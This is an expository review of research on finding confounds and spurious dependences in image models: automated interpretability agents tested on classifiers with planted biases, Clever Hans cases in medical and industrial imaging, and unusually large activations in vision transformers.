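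SAIA uses only images and scores, but Barez and colleagues describe agents that can also work with a network's internal numbers. Such an agent could look for a direction in these numbers that predicts a person's gender, then change the numbers along that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. An agent that uses only behaviour can't identify the mechanism, but its explanation is still useful if it predicts the scores of new images.

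### Building models with a known answer

Li and colleagues built 130 models by combining two existing networks. An object detector, Grounding DINO, gives a score O(x) for the target object. A second network then checks for the planted attribute. This is usually SigLIP, but for the age or gender of people it is FairFace, a classifier of faces. The combined score is

- a low random number if the detector finds no object
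- O(x) if it finds the object and the attribute is present
- (1 − α)O(x) if it finds the object and the attribute is absent.

The factor 1 − α is a correction, because the published descriptions of α conflict. According to the main text, the model multiplies the score by α when the attribute is absent, and a higher α means a stronger dependence. But multiplying by 0.9 would barely change the score, so a high α would mean a weak dependence. The appendix labels α = 1 "no discount", which fits multiplication by α, but in the reported results accuracy falls slightly for small α and collapses for large α. The descriptions nearly all fit if the factor is 1 − α and the "no discount" label belongs to α = 0. On this reading, a red-bus model with α = 0.9 that gives a red bus 0.80 would give an equally clear blue bus 0.08. With α = 0.5, the blue bus would get 0.40.

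The 18 kinds of dependence include the object's colour, material and setting, its state (such as a vase with flowers or a keyboard that someone is typing on), and the age or gender of people near it. Thirty models have demographic dependences that follow common associations, such as an apron detector that scores aprons higher when they appear with women. Another thirty reverse these associations, for example by scoring aprons higher when they appear with men.

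To evaluate a description, Li and colleagues generated ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. They divided the model's scores into high and low at a threshold and counted how many of the 20 predictions were right. If eight of the first ten scored high and nine of the second ten scored low, this predictiveness score would be 85%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

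They compared SAIA with three alternatives: a method like Hernandez and colleagues' MILAN, which describes only the top images; an agent like MAIA, which experiments but doesn't check its conclusion; and whichever of ten such agents gave the most predictive description. They also computed the predictiveness of the true description as an upper limit.

SAIA's predictiveness rose over the rounds and approached that limit. SAIA clearly beat all three alternatives at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, although the weaker dependences were harder to find. Repeated attempts alone do not explain its advantage, since it also beat the best of ten agents.

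However, the test favours SAIA, which revises its descriptions until they pass a check that is nearly the same as predictiveness. Li and colleagues also ran a comparison without this problem. They showed GPT-4 the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning to the true one. For the stronger dependences, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where 50% would mean no preference. By this measure, the self-check improved the descriptions only modestly.

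All 130 models have a planted dependence, so the benchmark can't show how often SAIA reports one that doesn't exist. SAIA's instructions also state that there are biases to find, and they list likely kinds, with surfboards on beaches as an example. Including some object detectors without a planted dependence would show whether SAIA ever concludes that it has found nothing.

### Combined and unfamiliar dependences

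Li and colleagues built ten more models with two planted attributes each. Five need both attributes, as in a bench detector that needs a wooden bench and a beach. The other five need only one. The table shows how many of the attributes each agent found.

| Models | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need both | MAIA-style | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Need both | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
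| Need either | MAIA-style | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Need either | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only five models of each kind, SAIA's success rates of 80% (95% Wilson interval 38% to 96%) and 20% (4% to 62%) are very uncertain. If both kinds were equally difficult for SAIA, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The second kind is also likely to be harder, because when either property is enough, changing one at a time has no effect, as with occlusion, and the agent may reject both correct hypotheses. For the bench detector that needs wood or a beach, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent also tends to stop once it has found one attribute, and propose a branching search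 to make it look for more.

SAIA was less successful with the reversed demographic dependences, though it still improved over the rounds. This is probably because both the language model and the image generator are biased toward the usual associations. For the prompt "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always produced an image of a man. If a tie detector gives men higher scores but every test image shows a man, comparing the scores can't reveal that dependence.

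To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues took a tie detector that gives higher scores to images of men and secretly replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the dependence at every proportion, but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. Because ties are commonly associated with men, SAIA might have guessed the dependence without evidence from the images. A harder test would use a detector that gives higher scores to images of women and a generator that draws only men. In another experiment, they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blank text, which produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and often switched to editing a real photograph.

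### What the agent found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also used SAIA on two ordinary trained models. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". For a version of YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving, it was the detection score for the object. The agent reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8 detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. It also reported CLIP's apparent reliance on classrooms to recognise teachers and YOLOv8's apparent reliance on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

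To check these findings, they used SAIA's explanations to select real photographs with and without each property. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and target | Generated, with property | Generated, without | Real, with property | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
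| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support for the findings. But the paper gives no margins of error for the averages, and the differences in real photographs are only 0.02 for teachers and 0.01 for wine glasses. Such small differences could still matter because CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range, but judging that would require knowing how much the scores vary between photographs of the same kind.

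The differences for YOLOv8 are much larger, but the photographs were chosen rather than edited, so they may differ in other ways. People on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera and easier to see than people elsewhere in a street. This might explain why the gap for pedestrians was twice as large in real photographs as in generated ones, and the gap for bikers five times as large. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photographs would be a more direct test.

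The target also affects what counts as a mistake. A teacher in a park looks like anyone else, so a classroom may be the best evidence in an image that someone is a teacher. A pedestrian is visible with or without a crosswalk, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause an accident. Li and colleagues leave these judgements to the people who use the models.

### Do planted dependences resemble learned ones?

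In Li and colleagues' models, a separate network checks for the attribute, and the score drops by a fixed proportion if the attribute is missing. Dependences in a trained network are rarely this simple. The network may respond partly to flowers and partly to their colour, and the effect may depend on the size of the vase. Success on the 130 models therefore shows that an agent can find simple dependences, but it may overstate how well the agent would do on a trained network.

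Even the known answers are only approximately right. A model described as relying on "a vase with flowers" actually relies on whatever SigLIP matches with those words, which might include a vase with flowers painted on it. An agent that reported this would describe the model more accurately than the known answer does, but a judge might give it a lower score.

Researchers can instead plant a dependence through the training data, so that the model has to learn it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats. Fireboats in photographs often spray jets of water, but a classifier trained on the unfiltered photographs was at least 99.6% accurate on new ones, so it had no shortcut to repair. The researchers therefore kept only training photographs of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one, using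 an SAE feature to decide which photographs had jets. The test photographs still included fireboats without jets, so a classifier that relied on the jet would make mistakes on the test.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained ten models to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with increasingly strong planted associations between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. Editing an X-ray to change its view changed the prediction in 11% of cases for the model without the association, and in 47% for the model with the strongest one. The AUROC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models, so it was little help in detecting the association. The 11% rate is a useful baseline because an investigator who saw it in an unfamiliar model might mistake it for evidence of a planted shortcut.

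Planting a dependence through training makes it more realistic, but the correct answer is less certain because the researcher knows which association was in the data and not exactly what the model learned from it. The fireboat classifier might respond to jets of water, to white spray of any kind, or to the colour of the water around the boat.

### When the agent makes its own test images

An agent that generates its own test images can confirm a wrong explanation if the image generator adds a confound. Suppose a vase classifier relies on flowers, but the agent concludes that it relies on living rooms. The generator puts flowers in nine of the ten living-room vases and in two of the ten vases elsewhere. The living-room explanation then predicts 9 + 8 = 17 of the 20 scores correctly, or 85%. To find the mistake, the agent would have to request images of empty vases in living rooms and vases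 of flowers in garages.

Using the same generator to find and to test an explanation can also inflate the result. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose a concept, generated five images of it, and recorded the neuron's average score on a scoreboard. The language model used the scoreboard to propose the next concept, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search found "weightlifting", which scored higher. On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons, and the initial vocabulary supplied the rest.

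LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark that also uses generated images, against 0.84 for the next best method. But LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator, and when the team gave LINE a different one, its benchmark scores fell, though they stayed above those of the other methods. On real photographs, the choice of generator made no difference, but the correlation between a neuron's scores and SigLIP's estimate of how well each image matched the label averaged only 0.047. This was still the best result of the four methods, and SigLIP's errors may have lowered it, but a high score on generated images is little evidence of how well a label fits the full range of a neuron's scores.

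### Keeping several hypotheses at once

An agent that considers only one explanation tends to test it on images that fit it. Some newer systems consider several. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's top images, proposes two concepts for each group, and generates images to test each concept. One neuron activated on 98% of the images generated for "curly dense coat" but only 26% of those for "small round beards". Across all evaluated neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for the method's concepts, compared with 58% for the best alternative. Part of this advantage arises because the method discards concepts that fail the test.

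LINE and the method of Ji and colleagues both test concepts on image models, but neither uses pictures designed to separate rival concepts, such as a picture of an empty vase or of loose flowers.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) do design such contrasts, but they tested their system only on language models. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not. It ranks the hypotheses by seven measures, revises them, and reports more than one if several unrelated hypotheses do about equally well. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised hypothesis beat the original for 79% of features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each original was compared with up to four revised hypotheses. If all five were equally good, a revised one would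 come first 80% of the time.

The value of a contrast can be measured in bits. Suppose each hypothesis predicts either a high or a low score for a picture, and those that predict a high score have a total probability of p. The expected information from testing the picture is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a unit may respond to vases, to flowers, only to both together, or to either one, and all four hypotheses are equally likely. They all predict a high score for flowers in a vase, so that picture provides 0 bits of information. An empty vase provides 1 bit, because only "vases" and "either" predict a high score. Loose flowers then separate the remaining two hypotheses. If the unit follows one of the four rules exactly, these two pictures are enough to identify which one.

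Current agents seem to be poor at choosing such pictures. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested them on a game with a hidden rule about coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, such as "an odd number of pieces". The agent sees one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't, then proposes new scenes and predicts whether each will follow it. In a version that described the scenes in text, agents based on language models gained less than 0.25 bits of information per scene on average, while random scenes gained 0.39 and a program with built-in knowledge of the possible rules gained 0.54. The language-model agents often repeated scenes they had already seen.

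One agent kept many hypotheses with estimated probabilities and used them to choose among ten candidate scenes. When it played with images, it predicted 76% to 81% of the scenes correctly, depending on the language model, but identified the rule in only 14% to 27% of games. People who played six of the 28 games predicted 54% of scenes correctly, yet found the rule 73% of the time. The language models were small or ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Still, the gap suggests that an agent can score high on a measure like Li and colleagues' predictiveness, which counts correct predictions, without finding the rule.

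## Confounds found in trained models

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse was getting the answers right without doing arithmetic.

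Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 90% to 100% of questions right when the questioner knew it and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. When Hans certainly couldn't see the questioner, he was right in 2 of 35 trials. When the questioner stepped forward into view, Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

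An earlier series with smaller blinders had been harder to interpret, because Pfungst couldn't tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had seen round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. This raises the success rate for unseen questioners from 24% to 53%, so mislabelling these trials could have made the wrong explanation seem correct.

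Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the cue, a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. He then gave the cue on purpose. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst did not move until the count reached 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

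Removing the cue showed that the correct answers depended on it, and giving it at the wrong moment showed that it could produce a wrong answer. Researchers who find a confound in an image model can run both tests, but they often run only one or neither.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers trained on it. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. Both were very accurate on horses, so their test results gave no reason to suspect a problem.

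Relevance propagation heatmaps of horse pictures were bright on the horse and rider for a deep network, but brightest in the lower left corner for a Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag in that corner, a small line of text that nobody had noticed was typical of horse pictures. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score considerably and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

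This classifier must have learned more than the tag, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. To find its other strategies, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for every horse picture and used a program to group similar heatmaps. The groups included two for the tag (one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures), one for horses with riders, and one for hurdles and other riding equipment.

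The same grouping exposed a confound in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the confound.

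Neither confound lowered the benchmark results, because the test photographs had the same tags and padding as the training photographs. But Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to miss horses in real use.

### Text that makes two X-rays similar

Many models learn without labels to turn images into vectors, and other people then train classifiers on those vectors, so a flaw in one model's vectors can affect many classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

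To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, researchers merged two collections of chest X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 taken before the pandemic, all negative. A public collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from many places. A simple classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's vectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans) of 88.6%.

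The results looked much worse when split by source. The classifier was right about all 45 NIH scans in the test set but raised a false alarm on 10 of the 25 negative GitHub scans (40%, 95% Wilson interval 23% to 59%). Because every positive scan came from GitHub, a classifier could score well on this test set just by recognising the source. Calling all GitHub scans positive and all NIH scans negative would give a balanced accuracy of 82% without detecting any disease.

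To see what the vectors had captured, Kauffmann and colleagues examined why PubMedCLIP gives two scans similar vectors. They measured the similarity of images x and x′ as

s = Σₖ Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′),

where Φₖ(x) is entry k of the vector for x. This score depends on which parts of one image match which parts of the other, so their method, BiLRP, divides it among pairs of parts. It runs relevance propagation once for every entry of both vectors and multiplies the results:

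Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ rᵢₖ r′ⱼₖ.

Here rᵢₖ is the relevance of part i of the first image to entry k, and r′ⱼₖ is the relevance of part j of the second image to the same entry.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries. In the first scan, entry 1 is 4, with 3 from printed text and 1 from the lungs, and entry 2 is 1, all from the lungs. In the second scan, entry 1 is 5, all from text, and entry 2 is 2, all from the lungs. The similarity is 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 22. Of this, 3 × 5 = 15 comes from pairing text with text, 1 × 5 = 5 from pairing the first scan's lungs with the second scan's text, and only 1 × 2 = 2 from pairing lungs with lungs. In practice there are billions of pixel pairs, so the researchers sum their contributions for each pair of patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

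For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the lines connected the text printed on the two scans. This was consistent with the classifier's heatmaps, in which annotations raised the COVID score of positive scans and markings in the upper right corner of the NIH scans lowered it. The negative GitHub scans have different markings, which could explain the false alarms. Since the markings are correlated with the label in these data, they are confounds rather than suppressors.

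The X-ray case has no equivalent of Pfungst's last test, though. Kauffmann and colleagues don't report erasing the text, or copying it from a positive scan to a negative one, and then recomputing the scores. The two collections probably also differ in contrast and cropping, so the text may be only part of the cause.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

A test of this kind on ordinary photographs compared three models trained without category labels (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) with one trained with labels, by fitting a simple classifier to each model's vectors. One task was to tell apart eight classes of truck, and the other was to tell apart sixteen classes of fish. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

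| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The researchers suspected a confound in the truck pictures after BiLRP linked two pictures of garbage trucks through a logo in the lower left corner. They then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test pictures. CLIP made 18 more mistakes than before, and in 43 of its 78 mistakes it labeled another kind of truck as a garbage truck. The logo hardly affected the other models. The researchers also removed the five channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed at 85.2%. Removing 20 channels reduced both to 81.2%.

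In the fish pictures, BiLRP highlighted the people holding the fish. Pictures in six of the sixteen classes often include a person, which helps a model guess the class. To remove this hint, Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the pictures with people and reweighted the classes so that those six no longer dominated. SimCLR then lost 3.6 points and Barlow Twins lost 7.5. In more than 70% of their mistakes, these models wrongly chose one of the six classes, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

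The evidence about fish is weaker than the evidence about logos because the researchers selected photographs instead of editing them. Pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller fish. The model trained with labels lost 4.3 points on pictures without people, more than SimCLR lost on pictures with people. The 7.5 points that Barlow Twins lost are harder to attribute to other differences between the pictures. CLIP lost only 2.7 points even though its heatmaps were bright on faces, so the heatmaps were a poor guide to how many points it would lose.

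### An anomaly detector that responded to fine texture

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied D2Neighbors, a deliberately simple detector for manufacturing defects. It compares the pixels of a new image x with those of N defect-free images u₁, …, u_N. If dⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the squared distance to image j, the anomaly score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) log((1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ)).

This is a soft version of the smallest distance, and γ controls how soft it is. For distances of 100, 120 and 400 and γ = 0.1, the score is about 110. The detector reached F1 scores of about 0.9 or more on five of the fifteen products and materials in MVTec-AD, a standard collection. These scores were unexpectedly good for a method that compares raw pixels, and the researchers wanted to know why.

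The first stage splits the score among the defect-free images in proportion to exp(−γdⱼ), so in the example the nearest image gets 88% and the next one 12%. The second stage splits each image's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The resulting heatmaps were bright mainly on the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background.

A third stage explains that part by also splitting the score among spatial frequencies. The discrete cosine transform rewrites any image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Converting the pixel differences into waves and back doesn't change the score, so researchers can insert this step into the calculation and read off what each wave contributes. Suppose there are only two pixels, with differences of 3 and 1. They contribute 9 and 1 to the squared distance, for a total of 10. The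 wave patterns give the same total, with (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 from the broad pattern, in which both pixels change together, and (3 − 1)²/2 = 2 from the fine one, in which they change in opposite directions.

In the industrial photographs, the real defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. Much of the unexplained background came from high-frequency detail, such as wood grain, specks on a pill and individual toothbrush bristles. If the detector depended on this detail, removing it should change the scores even though the products stayed the same.

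The researchers removed the confound by changing how they shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method kept one pixel from each small area and discarded the others, which turns fine texture into speckle. The new method averages neighbouring pixels, as better image software does. After the change, the average F1 score for the five categories fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective items that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. A seemingly harmless software update in a factory could have had the same effect.

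Better images can lead to more missed defects, as an invented example shows. An image of this size has 150,528 colour values. If speckle gives each value a variance of 0.01, independently in the new image and the reference, it adds about 3,010 to the squared distance. A defect that changes 1% of the values by 0.5 adds about 376. A sound item scores about 3,010 and a defective one about 3,386, so a threshold of 3,200 separates them. Smoothing the new image removes half of the speckle's contribution, and the defective item now scores about 1,880, far below the threshold. Setting a new threshold would help here, but only if someone knew the scores had shifted.

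How a detector measures distance also matters. The table gives F1 scores for three versions of D2Neighbors and for PatchCore, the detector that compares patch vectors from a trained network. The last column gives scores for detectors that blur every image first, in both training and use.

| Detector | Original resizing | Better resizing | Better resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
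| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Higher powers give more weight to a few large differences and less to many small ones, which fits the way the drops shrink from the first row to the third. PatchCore's F1 score fell most on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. Blurring removed nearly all of the drop for every detector, which is good evidence that high frequencies caused it.

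### Is the model or the data to blame?

The source tag on the horse pictures was an accident of the data, but Kauffmann and colleagues argue that confounds in models trained without labels come more from the model's structure and the way it learns than from the data. Their argument is most convincing for D2Neighbors, which was given only defect-free images and so could not have learned to associate speckle with defects. It responds to speckle because its formula counts every pixel and every frequency equally, and adding more defect-free photographs would not change the formula. A classifier trained with labels could learn to ignore the speckle.

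Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had already made this argument for three types of detector. One was a kernel density estimator, which is closely related to D2Neighbors. In images with very many pixels, the distances from a new image to all the reference images are nearly equal, and the score then reduces to roughly

o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

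where x̄ is the average reference image. Wood grain differs from the average almost everywhere, so it contributes far more than a few small holes. On wood this detector ranked defective pieces above sound ones 95% of the time, but the cosine similarity between its heatmaps and the true defects was only 0.32.

An autoencoder, which gives a high score to whatever it reconstructs badly, failed in a different way. It reconstructed a large contamination in the middle of a bottle quite well but the fine details at the bottle's edge badly, so the high score came from the edge. The detector correctly flagged the bottle as defective, but for a reason that would also apply to a clean bottle. Combining the three types of detector gave better results than using each alone, because their weaknesses differ.

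Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* that anomaly detectors trained to map normal images close to a single point can rely too heavily on watermarks in the data.

The argument from structure is less secure for the models that learn vectors. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar vectors to two different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the model represent the fish. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps identify the right caption. These explanations are plausible, but CLIP was also trained on a different set of pictures, so its response to logos could come from its data, its training method or both. A collection in which every positive scan comes from one source would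 be a problem for any model, including the COVID classifier.

### Brain outlines and scanner noise

Medical images are prone to confounds because hospitals differ in their equipment, software and patients. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues studied networks that tell the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people (*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, 2025). Researchers usually use software to remove the skull from such scans first, which leaves a sharp outline around the brain. Removing the skull raised accuracy from 71% to 82% in a set of 1,980 scans, and the heatmaps were bright along the outline.

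To test whether the outline was enough, the team made every point in the scans either black or white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on the result. These networks were 78% to 82% accurate, depending on the brightness threshold between black and white. The contrast inside the tissue had added very little, though many people would expect a network to use it.

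This confirms that shape is sufficient for the task, but not that the original networks used only shape, because the team trained a new network for each kind of image instead of testing an old one on altered images. The heatmaps of the old and new networks correlated at 0.51 to 0.58, which suggests that the networks relied on partly similar areas. Skull-stripping may matter less than the title suggests, since one set of black-and-white scans with the skull intact gave 78%.

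Calling the outline a confound is debatable too. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the shape contains real evidence of the disease, unlike a source tag on a horse picture. But a network that relies on the outline may overlook early changes in the tissue, or give different answers when a hospital uses different software to remove the skull.

A network can learn to recognise scanner noise, which has no connection with disease. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, compared four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own traces, such as streaks from broken sensors. After the team had corrected the images for the known faults, a network could still tell two of the scanners apart perfectly. Even when it was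 given only squares of the image 3 millimetres wide, its AUROC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

The team then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, while varying how strongly the disease was associated with the scanner. They measured the association with the coefficient φ, which is 0 for no association and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If there are as many patients as healthy people and each scanner contributed the same number of images, a φ of −0.5 means that 75% of the patients were on one scanner and 25% on the other.

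Networks trained at this strength did well on test sets with the same association, but did steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. They tended to give false alarms on images from one scanner and miss patients on images from the other. Networks trained without the association did equally well on all the test sets. When φ was 1 or −1, the diagnosis depended only on the scanner, and the heatmaps had moved from the tissue to the areas above the skin and at the edges, where the scanner noise is most visible.

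Bender and colleagues changed only the association and kept the task the same, which is a strong test, and the effect grew as the association got stronger. But they set the association themselves, so their results show what would happen if a study scanned most of its patients on one machine, not that an existing diagnostic system has this fault.

### One disease as a sign of another

In chest X-rays, a real disease can be the confound. Sick patients often have several conditions at once, so a network trained to report many findings may use one as evidence of another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this by using an image generator to add a single finding, such as a lung mass, to X-rays that had none, and comparing each model's scores before and after.

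Adding a finding to an image also raised every tested model's scores for findings that had not been added. In Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the tested findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Heatmaps for one of the other models were bright on the added finding even when the score was for a different disease. In practice, this reduces specificity, since a patient with one condition may get a warning for several.

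Some of these increases may be correct. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited for most other findings, and in 92% of those edited for fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart is correct for those images. Other increases may come from the editing itself, which the comparison can't rule out because it did not include a placebo edit.

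Training a model on real and edited X-rays together greatly reduced the problem. On PadChest, a dataset not used in training, the AUROC for hernia rose from 0.78 to 0.90, though for lung masses it fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83. But because each edit added only one finding, the retrained model tended to score other findings too low when one was present.

Similarly, a classifier can learn to detect a disease's treatment instead of the disease. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to look for this confound without drain labels. It trains a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the vectors of an X-ray model and keeps the 120 features that best separate scans with and without pneumothorax.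 A language model then rates how likely each one is to mark something other than evidence of the disease. These ratings are only guesses about what each feature responds to.

### How common are such confounds?

Case reports cannot show how common confounds are, because researchers tend to look where they expect a problem and seldom publish searches that find nothing. *ShortKit-ML* lists further documented examples in medicine, including rulers, markers for the left and right side of the body, and the model of scanner, which predicts hip fractures. The list shows how varied confounds are, but it omits the trained models in which researchers looked for confounds and found none.

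Kauffmann and colleagues describe the effect as widespread in models trained without labels. They tested four models that learn vectors, using three tasks. They also tested two types of anomaly detector, using the five categories where the simpler type did best. These results show that the problem isn't confined to one model, but they aren't enough to estimate how common it is. The findings of Li and colleagues' agent on CLIP and YOLOv8 aren't enough either, because they also come from a few chosen targets.

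Estimating how often units depend on a confound would require a random sample of units, a test chosen in advance and a report of every result. If none of 60 randomly chosen units depended on a confound, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. That figure would cover only the confounds the test could detect. Inspecting heatmaps by eye, for example, did not reveal the blue padding around the aeroplanes.

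## Unusually large activations in vision transformers

Some vision transformers produce vectors for a few image patches that are many times longer than the rest, often in plain areas such as a bare wall or a clear sky. A unit can then activate strongly at a patch that shows nothing of interest. Researchers who traced these large values found that the patch's content only partly explains them, and that much of the cause is the network's own processing.

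### A vector's length as a score

The length, or norm, of a patch vector h = (h₁, …, h_d) is

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²).

This is one number per patch, so the norm is itself a unit. It also affects units that measure a direction w, because

w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose w has length 1. A petal patch with a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 10, while a wall patch with a norm of 450 and a cosine of only 0.03 scores 13.5. The vase unit then peaks on the wall, although the petals match its direction much better. Many units take their input after a normalisation step that removes most of the difference in length, so the size of this effect depends on where in the network the unit is.

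Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, plotted the norms of patch vectors from the largest version of DINOv2. The plot had two separate peaks. Most norms were between 0 and 100. The team called patches with norms above 150 outliers, and these made up 2.37% of all patches.

A cut-off is harder to justify when no gap separates the large norms from the rest. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, treated the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, whether or not they stood out. In their plots for 5,000 photographs, OpenCLIP-B, an open version of CLIP, has two peaks. DeiT3-S, trained with category labels, has a single peak with a long tail, and the base version of DINOv2 has one narrow peak and no visible outliers.

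### The first explanation

Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers in the largest DINOv2 emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2 they examined, only the three largest had outliers. At the start of the network, patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their four neighbours, so the network would lose little information by discarding their details.

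Outliers were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs usually show background. Counts of outliers by position over many images also had vertical stripes, which were unrelated to the photographs. The original software had shrunk a 16-by-16 grid of position vectors to 7 by 7 without smoothing during training, and the stripes disappeared in models trained with smoothing.

To find out what the outliers contain, the team trained probes, simple linear models that each predict something about the image from one vector. The last column of the table is for the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch.

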